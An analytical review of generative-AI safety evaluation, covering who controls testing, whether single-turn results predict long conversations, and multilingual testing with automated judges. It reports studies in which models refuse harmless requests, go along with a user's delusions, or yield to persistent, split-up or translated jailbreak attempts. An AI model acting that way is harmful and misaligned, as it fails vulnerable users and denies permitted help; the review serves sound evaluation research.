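Safety engineers used to assess a process by checking each part separately. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* traces this approach to industries that handled hazardous materials in closed, predictable settings. The approach suits software badly, because people use software in ways its designers didn't plan, and parts can combine to cause harm even when none of them has failed. Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI testing still checks parts separately. A test of a model's output can indicate a possible harm, but whether the harm occurs depends on who uses the system, why, and in what circumstances.

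The framework sorts existing tests into three layers, each adding more context than the one before. It assigns the main responsibility for each layer to whoever is best placed to study it.

| Layer | What researchers examine | Methods | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Outputs, training data, filters | Benchmarks, human raters, adversarial probing | Model developers, with outside auditors as a check |
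| Human interaction | How people use the system, whom it works for, what it does to them | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Companies that build applications on the model |
| Systemic impact | Institutions, the economy, the environment | Pilots and staged releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Governments, civic groups and other third parties |

Researchers can work on all three layers at once. They can even begin on systemic impact before a model exists, by studying what a comparable technology did to jobs. No layer makes another unnecessary. For example, a harm may be too slight to detect in any one user's conversations but still show up across a population.

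Arithmetic from Yu and colleagues shows how much a score can change when testers take real use into account. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in practice:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

One of their examples is Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic. It refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which makes it look moderately worse at the second. But in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests had a prevalence of 0.05% and sexual ones 5.93%. The formula therefore gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 100,000 queries, and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints a figure equal to 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

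Even the adjusted figure measures only how often users would get an answer that the model should have refused. One answer about self-harm may matter more than 900 pieces of erotica, and finding out how many users came to harm requires studying the users themselves.

Critics could accept all of this and still doubt that a consortium can do it. AILuminate can test every model with the same 12,000 prompts. A study of users takes much longer, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results come in. General-purpose systems also have no fixed set of users or settings to study. Weidinger and colleagues accept much of this criticism, acknowledging that institutions are complex and noisy and that some direct effects may not be known until after release.

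Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with hypothetical uses. Testers would pick a high-risk application, list the steps a user would take to complete a task, and evaluate the system at each step. Later they would compare their findings with results from monitoring real use. Weidinger and colleagues also want evaluation to become more standardised, so they don't object to shared tests as such.

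This reply is fairly convincing for human interaction. A consortium could agree on one task, one way of recruiting participants and one outcome measure, and then repeat the study with several models. It is less convincing for systemic impact, because all the models in use affect public trust or the job market at once, so a study could find a serious problem without being able to grade any single model.

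### Settle who controls the testing

Every test depends on someone's decision about what counts as harm. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that having the right to make that decision matters more than taking part in the project. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and the Network's three joint testing exercises. They distinguish design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control of the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs.

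An institute can take part in a shared test with little control over how it is run or scored. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for the Network's exercise on agents, but according to the published record, other institutes ran them and scored the answers with their own tools. Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, and they don't think more resources on the same terms would close it.

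Their argument is a problem for anyone who just wants longer lists of languages and harms. Suppose a benchmark adds Swahili, and an institute abroad chooses the harms, runs the models and owns the graders, while Swahili speakers translate the prompts and label the responses. Those speakers can't repeat the test when a new model comes out, or add a danger that the designers hadn't heard of. When the project's money runs out, they are no more able to test models than before, but other people now believe that models have been tested in Swahili.

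Control can be uneven among rich countries too. The Network's guidance on automated evaluation builds on a draft by NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the members' preliminary consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, and that the US takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. This doesn't make the guidance wrong, but a country that writes the first draft has more influence over what everyone measures than one that comments on it.

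Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published documents they relied on as evidence for this view can't show whether an institute was kept out of a role or didn't want it. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role as Kenya and may have been happy with it. There is also a good reason to let one institute run all the models, since identical settings make the results easier to compare. The link between controlling infrastructure and being independent is partly a matter of definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

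They take Canada's case as evidence that national income alone doesn't explain the division of roles, which reflects how the exercises assign the work. Even an institute that chose its role may be unable to repeat the test alone. They propose that each participant lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring. Everyone could still take the same test, so the results would remain comparable. They plan interviews to find out how the institutes agreed on their roles, which should reveal more than the documents can.

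### The facts on which the views depend

Much of this disagreement is about whether results from easy tests carry over to harder conditions. The ranking of models might carry over, so that the safer of two chatbots on single prompts is also the safer one in a long conversation. The failure rate might also carry over, so that a model that fails on 1% of single prompts fails about 1% of the time elsewhere. A company choosing between two chatbots may need only the ranking, but a government deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the failure rate.

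Starting with single prompts has little downside if their results carry over to long conversations. Otherwise, a quick test used as a screen could pass some of the models that most need further testing.

The same goes for languages. If the English ranking holds in Hausa or Khmer, a shared English test with some spot checks might be enough for a buyer. If it doesn't, someone has to write and grade tests in each language. That work would depend on native speakers, and it would matter a great deal whether they have a say in it.

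People who worry mainly about security have the most reason to care about testing long tasks. Breaking into a computer network takes many steps, as would most of the damage an agent could do on its own. If short tests don't predict how agents behave over hours or days, a security institute that relies on them could miss the risks it was set up to find.

Real use is the hardest thing for shared tests to cover. Studies with human participants could be an occasional check if scores from model tests predicted what happens to users, but if the scores predict poorly, adding another 10,000 prompts to the tests won't help.

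The reason for the gaps also matters. Waiting is reasonable if nobody yet knows how to test these areas well, and the Network's list of omitted subjects can then serve as a plan of work. Waiting won't help if the methods exist but the people who pay for testing prefer quick and comparable numbers.

Evidence can settle only part of the argument over who should pay and who should decide. Researchers can find out whether regulators have the means to test chatbots and whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles, but not how much of a biosecurity budget a government should give up to test chatbots in Hausa.

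## Whether one-turn results hold in longer conversations

AILuminate grades a chatbot on its answer to a single message, but people may talk to a chatbot for hours. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a one-turn test can roughly predict which models will be safer in a long conversation, but not how often they will fail. Many models become less safe as a conversation continues, though a few recent ones become safer.

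### Three things that can go wrong

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. A one-turn test can't detect this because it covers only the first reply.

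A user can also spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look innocent. Someone might write about being furious with an ex-partner and, ten messages later, ask how to find out where a person lives. A one-turn test that used only the last message would count a helpful answer as safe. Testers can partly fix this by pasting all the user's messages into one prompt, but that leaves out the model's replies. The messages may even be in separate chats, as OpenAI pointed out in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of models that accept images, also covers the reverse order, in which the user starts with a plainly harmful request and follows it with neutral-looking questions.

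A conversation can change the user. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study with simulated patients, describes chatbots that gradually give too much reassurance or take on something like a doctor's authority, without any single reply being clearly bad. Over days or weeks, the patient may come to depend on them. A one-turn test can't detect either. A multi-turn test can show whether the model encourages dependence, but only a study of real people can show whether they become dependent.

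### What a 1% failure rate means over 50 turns

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply at every turn, regardless of earlier turns. It would pass a one-turn test 99% of the time, but its chance of completing 50 turns without a harmful reply would be 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. It would therefore give at least one harmful reply in about 39.5% of 50-turn conversations.

Real turns affect each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The general formula is:

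P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₅₀)

Here h₁ is the chance of failing at the first turn, and each later h is the chance of failing at that turn if the model hasn't failed yet. Statisticians call this the hazard rate, and researchers have begun to apply it to conversations, as in *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of safety training. If a long conversation weakens a safeguard, the hazard rate rises. If it rose steadily from 1% at the first turn to 3% at the fiftieth, the chance of a failure within those fifty turns would be about 64%, compared with 39.5% if it stayed at 1%.

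Other kinds of dependence between turns make a failure less likely in a long conversation. The 1% one-turn failure rate might come from a model that always fails one user in 100 and never fails the rest. Only 1% of conversations would then contain a failure, however long they were. Early caution can also carry forward. In a simulated conversation from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a model that had once urged a deluded user to seek help kept doing so, more forcefully, as the delusion grew.

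The 1% also comes from a test that consists mostly of harmful requests, while most turns in an ordinary conversation contain none. The 39.5% is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a user who keeps asking for something dangerous, but it is far too high for an ordinary conversation, such as one about planning a holiday.

The same arithmetic applies to multi-turn results. *TRACE* (2026), which uses seven kinds of multi-turn attack, counts an attack as successful if any turn produces a harmful reply. Under this rule, longer conversations fail more often even if the risk is the same at every turn. With a 1% risk per turn, a seven-turn conversation fails 6.8% of the time. To tell whether a safeguard weakens during a conversation, researchers need the failure rate at each turn.

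### Splitting one request over several messages

The most direct comparison gives a model the same content twice, once spread over a conversation and once merged into a single message. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, made this comparison with 16 models, keeping the facts, their order and the final request the same.

Merging the split content lowered the benchmark's two average scores by only 1.21 and 2.07 percentage points. On the first score, seven models did better with the merged version and nine did worse. These results suggest that splitting the content isn't dangerous in itself, because merging it should then have helped most models. Some models changed much more than the average, which would matter to someone choosing a single model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 9.40 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 6.50.

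Other comparisons have found large differences in both directions. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) covers older, small models. On its "global" test set, Phi gave harmful answers 9.34% of the time in one turn and 35.38% over several. On the "local" set, Qwen-2's rate of harmful answers fell from 79.29% in one turn to 8.59% over several.

*SafeMT* (2025) compares a single prompt with dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns, again for models that accept images. Harmful responses generally became more common as the dialogues got longer, and some models were already much worse after two turns. But a single harmless exchange before the harmful request may make little difference. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), such an exchange reduced the activation of an internal signal linked to refusal from 93.0% to 89.5%, though this signal may not match what the model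 writes.

The decline is clearer on ordinary tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, in which the user revealed the instructions bit by bit. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the user gave the full instructions at once. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. If safety follows the same pattern, averages will understate the problem, because one very bad reply can be enough to cause harm.

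### Asking the same question after a long history

Another design keeps the final message the same and changes what comes before it. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) began with a conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe he lives in a computer simulation. GPT-5.0 Instant wrote the chatbot's replies and increasingly went along with him. The researchers then gave five models twelve test messages on subjects such as stopping medication or cutting off family. Each model answered them with no history, with the first 50 turns of Lee's conversation, and with all 116 turns.

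Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history, so a one-turn test would have revealed its risky behaviour.

The other two models became safer. GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history. With no history, GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes treated a delusional remark as philosophy or metaphor, but the earlier conversation gave it evidence that Lee was unwell. A one-turn test would have made GPT-5.2 Instant look less safe than it was in a long conversation with a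 delusional user.

The study used one invented user and mostly one reply per message, so the exact scores are uncertain. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It tested models on short stretches of these conversations, with or without earlier messages from the same chat. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short stretch alone and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added.

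An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of inappropriately close relationships with the user by about 6, but had no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harm. GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies as the history grew, whereas GPT-5.2 Instant improved, but the two studies scored different things. Lee's conversation also escalates steadily towards an obvious crisis, so it may be easier for a model to recognise than the real conversations.

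In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who slowly develops psychotic ideas. Three recent Claude models began to treat the situation as a clinical problem between days 3 and 6. Six other models took until day 21 or later, and four never did. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem on day 7 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. A test using only the first message or only the last would not have shown these differences in timing.

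Longer conversations can also make models more cautious. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that as the dialogue went on, the refusal rates of models playing a character reached or exceeded those of the same models without a character. The models playing a character also refused more safe requests, a drawback for users that a test counting only refusals of harmful requests would have missed.

### What persistence does

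The largest declines come from tests in which a user keeps pressing for something harmful. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) gave three open models two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who wouldn't give up. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model, Llama Guard 4, labelled safe.

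| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These are rates for individual replies, so they don't rise just because a longer conversation offers more chances to fail. In every row, about two thirds to three quarters of the total fall had happened by the sixth reply. A shared test with six exchanges would therefore reveal most of the problem and cost much less to run than one with 51.

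Salmani and Lewis call their results a proof of concept. They used only two requests and one judge, which may have become stricter after reading a hostile conversation. The simulated users' messages became milder as the conversations continued, so increasingly harmful wording can't fully explain the decline. But Salmani and Lewis can't separate the effect of length from that of repetition or of the model's own earlier concessions. Some studies isolate length by adding filler text, as *When Refusals Fail* (2025) does with agents.

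According to Salmani and Lewis, one automated multi-turn attack from earlier research succeeds on most tasks in fewer than five turns. Fairly short conversations may therefore be enough to test resistance to skilled attackers, but testing what happens to a vulnerable person over weeks requires much longer conversations.

### Rankings hold up better than failure rates

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) ranked models on single requests and again on conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.732, where 1 would mean an identical order. InternLM2.5-20B fell from first on single requests to third on conversations, GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

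A buyer could therefore use the one-turn ranking to draw up a shortlist, but the top-ranked model could easily be the wrong choice. Nicholls and colleagues found similar results. GPT-5.2 Instant already looked safer than GPT-4o with no history, but the gap between their risk scores grew from 0.44 to 1.46 after 50 turns.

Failure rates carry over to longer conversations much less well. All three models Salmani and Lewis tested would have passed a screen based on the first reply, because their first replies to the weapons request were all safe, but by the 51st reply fewer than half were safe.

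### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August 2025, then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a question before answering. OpenAI had found in tests that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. By late September it was testing the system, which chooses a model for each message, according to the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025).

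*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. OpenAI then tested its models on a new set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the latest models stayed above 95% reliability, but OpenAI designed and ran this test itself. The mental health experts who rated responses for the same project agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so the right answer in a hard case is often debatable.

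In May 2026 OpenAI added safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about warning signs in a user's earlier chats. It reported that its updates had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The announcement doesn't include the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

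Outside evidence supports part of OpenAI's account. GPT-5.2 Instant did far better than GPT-4o with Lee's conversation, and Moore and colleagues found delusional behaviour in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies and 50.3% of GPT-4o's. But GPT-5.4 still got worse with a longer history, so the problem OpenAI described in 2025 is smaller but still exists.

### Who plays the user

Every multi-turn test needs someone or something to write the user's messages. The options differ in how realistic they are and how easily another team can repeat the test.

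| Source of the user's messages | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Poor once the model departs from the expected answers | High, because every model gets the same messages |
| Recorded conversation | Messages can be real, but another model wrote the earlier replies | High |
| Simulated user | Reacts to the model, but often unlike a person | Moderate, because the conversation can change with each run |
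| Human tester | Usually the best | Low, because people are slow, costly and inconsistent |

A fixed script works only while the model gives roughly the answers that the script's writer expected. Suppose the writer expected the model to offer two options, so the scripted user replies "the second one". If the model asks a question instead, the reply makes no sense, and from then on the test measures how the model handles a confusing user. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes replies such as "yes" and "how?" that stop making sense in the same way.

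Prewritten user messages can be unfair to safer models, whose replies may be the first to stop fitting the script. A model that urges the user to call a doctor might next receive a message that ignores the advice. In Sterna and colleagues' script, the user keeps reporting new experiences, so the messages can still make sense after some unexpected replies. Even so, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the final message.

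Tests that use recorded conversations avoid some of these problems by asking for one new reply at a time. Moore and colleagues continued each turn from the original transcript, leaving out the tested model's earlier answers. This keeps the conversation coherent but can't show whether a better answer on turn 5 would have prevented the crisis on turn 15. It also attributes the transcript's replies to the tested model, even when another model wrote them. Given Lee's history, GPT-5.2 Instant apologised for another model's failure to redirect him earlier.

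Simulated users can respond to what the model does. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, one language model plays the user and is told which weakness to probe, while the model under test receives only its character and the conversation so far. The researchers generate 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths, from one to seven turns, which human testers could hardly do for every new model.

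Simulated users are often too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike than the people, and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them. A safety test could go wrong in the same way if its simulated patient accepts a referral that a real patient would argue about. Telling the simulated user to be difficult helps, but then the test may represent only difficult users.

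The errors also vary between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. The simulations also underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the scores.

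Simulated users may still be good enough for ranking models on some tasks. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that simulated users in *SimulatorArena* (2025) produced rankings that closely matched human ones, but only for maths tutoring and document writing. A shared safety test would need a similar comparison with real people for each kind of user it is meant to represent.

Even a test with realistic users may not reflect the product the public uses, because researchers usually test models through the interface for software developers instead of the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. OpenAI's message routing and safety summaries are features of ChatGPT, so a test that calls the model directly could miss these protections, which OpenAI added for long conversations. It could also miss risks from the app, such as a memory of earlier chats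 that keeps a delusion going.

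## Whether English results hold in low-resource languages

In tests so far, models have usually been somewhat less safe in other languages than in English, especially when a user tries to get around their safeguards. But the gap varies a lot between models, and for some harms models do worse in English. The measurements are also less reliable outside English, because many of the prompts are translations and judge models make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

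### Ten languages and two models

Nine public institutes and government offices studied this question in the Network's second joint testing exercise. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). The languages were English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The institutes ran the tests before February 2025, so both models are now old.

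The institutes took 699 prompts from three existing tests. AILuminate supplied 400, with 100 each on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Another 251 came from a Meta cybersecurity test and cover jailbreaking, which means trying to make a model ignore its instructions, for example by getting it to reveal a password. The other 48 came from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset, and concern private and sensitive information, which brought the total on privacy to 148.

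Translators and translation software produced more than 6,000 new prompts in the other nine languages, and native speakers checked them. Some languages got only part of the set. For example, the Cantonese and Farsi tests did not include the jailbreak prompts.

Singapore's institute sent the prompts to both models. A third model, the judge, labelled each reply as acceptable or not, and as a refusal or not. An acceptable reply had to be both safe and relevant. Annotators who knew the language then reviewed the judge's labels, and the published pass rates use the annotators' decisions where they disagreed with the judge. Vij and colleagues call the two models A and B and don't say which is which.

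Model A had an average pass rate of 85.1% and Model B 73.7%. In every language, Model A stayed above 80% and Model B above 60%, within roughly 10 to 15 points of their English results. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, including in Japanese and Mandarin as well as Kiswahili. Both models were best at protecting intellectual property in most languages, and worst at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

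The institutes that annotated each language also published some results of their own:

| Language | Comparison with English |
|---|---|
| Japanese | Jailbreaks worked 63.7% of the time on one model and 33% on the other, against 26.3% and 23% in English |
| Korean | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| French | About 1 point apart on average, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks |
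| Farsi | 21 replies were unacceptable where the English reply was acceptable, out of 496 |
| Cantonese | Replies that failed only in Cantonese were about as common as replies that failed only in English |

The Japanese figures are the most useful to someone choosing a model. The two models were about 3 points apart on jailbreaks in English and about 31 points apart in Japanese. The same model did better in both languages, but a buyer who saw only the English results would have expected little difference in Japanese.

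The two models' results in Kiswahili also differed sharply in most categories of harm, by up to 31 percentage points. One model officially supports several languages and the other lists only English, which might explain the gap, but readers can't check because the models are anonymous. Kenya's annotators found replies that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. In one case, a model refused to reveal a secret word but included it in the same reply.

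In every language, the models' refusals mostly included an explanation or a legal alternative. But English refusals often began with "I cannot", while Farsi refusals tended to start with the explanation and sometimes never stated the refusal. Vij and colleagues attribute this difference to politeness, since a flat refusal can seem rude in Farsi, French, Korean and Japanese.

When a Farsi prompt supported denying girls an education, the model disagreed only mildly, saying that girls could benefit from schooling. Its English reply condemned the idea. Both replies counted as acceptable, so the pass rate does not reflect this difference, even though a softer answer can be worse.

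### Is English always safest?

Some of the clearest evidence that models are safest in English comes from a much smaller test. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the 75 English replies was unsafe, compared with 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages.

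Gaikwad calls this an existence proof, and the numbers are fragile. A small judge model graded everything, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies. The significance test treats the 375 replies as independent, although they answer the same 75 requests in five translations. With only 75 prompts, the true English rate could also be as high as about 5%.

The joint exercise also has several results in which English scored lower than other languages. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for Model A and about 14 points below it for Model B. Comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the gap, but the weakness in English was real. When asked how to find someone's home address from an IP address, a model answering in English warned that this could be illegal and then outlined how to do it.

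Other differences in favour of non-English languages amount to very few prompts. Both models scored 6 to 8 points higher in French than in English on private information, a difference of two or three prompts out of 36. One model passed 91.7% of the AnswerCarefully prompts in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one prompt.

A model can also look safe because it doesn't understand the question. One French prompt told the model to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, then asked about the first crewed moon landing in a simple cipher. The model decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and this counted as acceptable. Gaikwad found the same problem with copyright. Llama would reproduce English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so Gaikwad left the copyright prompts out of the results because they were measuring ability. This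 protection will disappear as models get better at Yoruba.

Too much caution can also raise a model's score on a test that counts only unsafe replies. In Farsi, for example, Model A often refused harmless questions about intellectual property that it answered in English.

More often than not, models resist jailbreaks best in English, but English is not always the safest language. For ordinary harmful requests, the differences between languages are often smaller and depend more on the model and the subject.

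### What a translated test leaves out

A translated test covers only the harms in the original. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of 200 prompts for Indian languages, includes incitement between religious or caste communities and fake payment requests on UPI, India's instant payment system. An American team writing the original test could easily leave both out.

Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. The devices worked well for that group but missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients. More measurements on the original group would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, an automated attack that searches an English list of harms more thoroughly will not find harms missing from that list.

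Gaikwad accepts that fixing problems when users report them has probably helped. An earlier study broke GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time in late 2023, compared with 9.3% in the new test, although the models and methods differ. But incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so the people who decide what to fix may never hear about a scam that spreads through Hausa voice messages.

Individual prompts can also lose meaning in translation. One of the Cantonese prompts tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators worked from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired, so the request was no longer harmful. Leaving Western names in a translation mixes languages, but the models often failed to recognise Cantonese versions of people's names.

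The prompts may not resemble how people write, either. The Farsi translations were formal, but native speakers may well chat in informal Farsi, which differs substantially. Many people also code-switch, or mix languages within a conversation or sentence, and testing one language at a time doesn't measure how a model handles this.

The models sometimes replied in a different language from the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. The other answered 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. The Cantonese result therefore largely reflects replies in other languages, and someone who reads only Cantonese might not have been able to use a safe answer.

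### Judges that grade some languages worse

Automated grading made the languages look more alike than they were. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the joint exercise, describes the automated judge's results as fairly comparable across languages. Discrepancies appeared when people read the models' replies, especially in Telugu and Farsi.

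In the full results, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, they disagreed on no more than 5%. Japanese has far more text available than Kiswahili, so the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to how well a judge will do.

In French, the judge and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, but less often on whether it was a refusal. The headline figures may therefore include many disagreements that matter less, because the reply was safe whether or not it counted as a refusal.

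Japan's institute published enough detail to separate the two. For the 400 AILuminate prompts in Japanese, its tables give these results:

| | Unacceptable replies, according to annotators | How many the judge caught | Pass rate from the judge | Pass rate from annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 89.8% | 79.8% |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 97.3% | 92.5% |

The judge missed more than half of the unacceptable replies, and it never failed a reply that the annotators passed. Japan's institute thought this made the judge promising as a screening tool. But a screen picks out replies for people to check, so it should miss very little, even if it raises some false alarms. This judge erred in the opposite direction from AILuminate's judges, whose thresholds show that MLCommons chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss less.

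The judge's most common mistake across languages was to pass replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. One prompt gave a man's name and address and asked about running a DNA test on a lock of his hair. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start. It also rejected a ballad about a gunslinger with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version about a man called Caleb.

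The human labels also have problems. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi had only one. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds about the same reply. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so their true disagreement with the judge could be larger.

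Research outside safety testing has found judges inconsistent too. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same answers to grade in up to 25 languages. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two languages get the same verdict, and Pₑ is how often they would by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged about 0.3 and was lower for low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor models trained on many languages were reliably more consistent.

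A kappa of 0.3 understates how often verdicts matched across languages. All the answers in the study were correct, so a good judge should have approved nearly everything, and chance agreement was very high. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, which implies that any two languages got the same verdict about 96% of the time. The low kappa means that the few rejections fell on different answers in different languages. That inconsistency is still a problem for safety tests, where most replies may be fine and a judge is useful for finding the few that aren't.

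Translating the judge's instructions doesn't reliably help. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected more than a million scores from four judges in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages. The judges scored mostly human-written answers from 1 to 5. With instructions in the language of the answer instead of English, one judge's average score rose by 0.83 points and another's fell by 0.32. In Yoruba, the largest drop was 2.16 points. On translation tasks in low-resource languages, the judges' scores gave almost unrelated rankings of the seven prompting methods tested, with a correlation of 0.04.

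Filters built for particular languages reduce the gap with English but don't eliminate it. *IndicGuard* (2026), a safety classifier for Indic languages, labelled replies with 87.1% accuracy in English, 85.2% in Marathi and 79.3% in Kannada. A shared benchmark would need its automatic judges checked against native speakers in every language it adds, so automatic grading would save less.

### Tests that native speakers write

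For AILuminate, Tattle Civic Tech wrote its 2,000 prompts in Hindi instead of translating them. Chandhiramowuli, who helped Tattle define the hazards and plan the workshops, describes the project with Wang and Taylor in *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026). Tattle recruited 23 people who used Hindi in everyday life, many of whom belonged to or worked closely with marginalised communities.

The participants met online six times, for 90 minutes each. In small groups, they discussed a harm, wrote prompts in a shared document and built variations on each other's ideas. Tattle chose hate as the first category, and the participants chose sex-related crimes as the second. Unlike translators of finished prompts, they also had a say in how to define the hazards.

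According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons' main suppliers relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture, and MLCommons commissioned Tattle to address these weaknesses. Ghosh and colleagues document this difference in method but leave the comparison of the prompts themselves to a separate report from 2025. The difference makes Tattle's prompts more likely to reflect real abuse, but it doesn't establish that models fail on them more often, which is what a buyer would want to know. MLCommons included the prompts in a Hindi version of the benchmark, but by June 2026 it had published no Hindi results.

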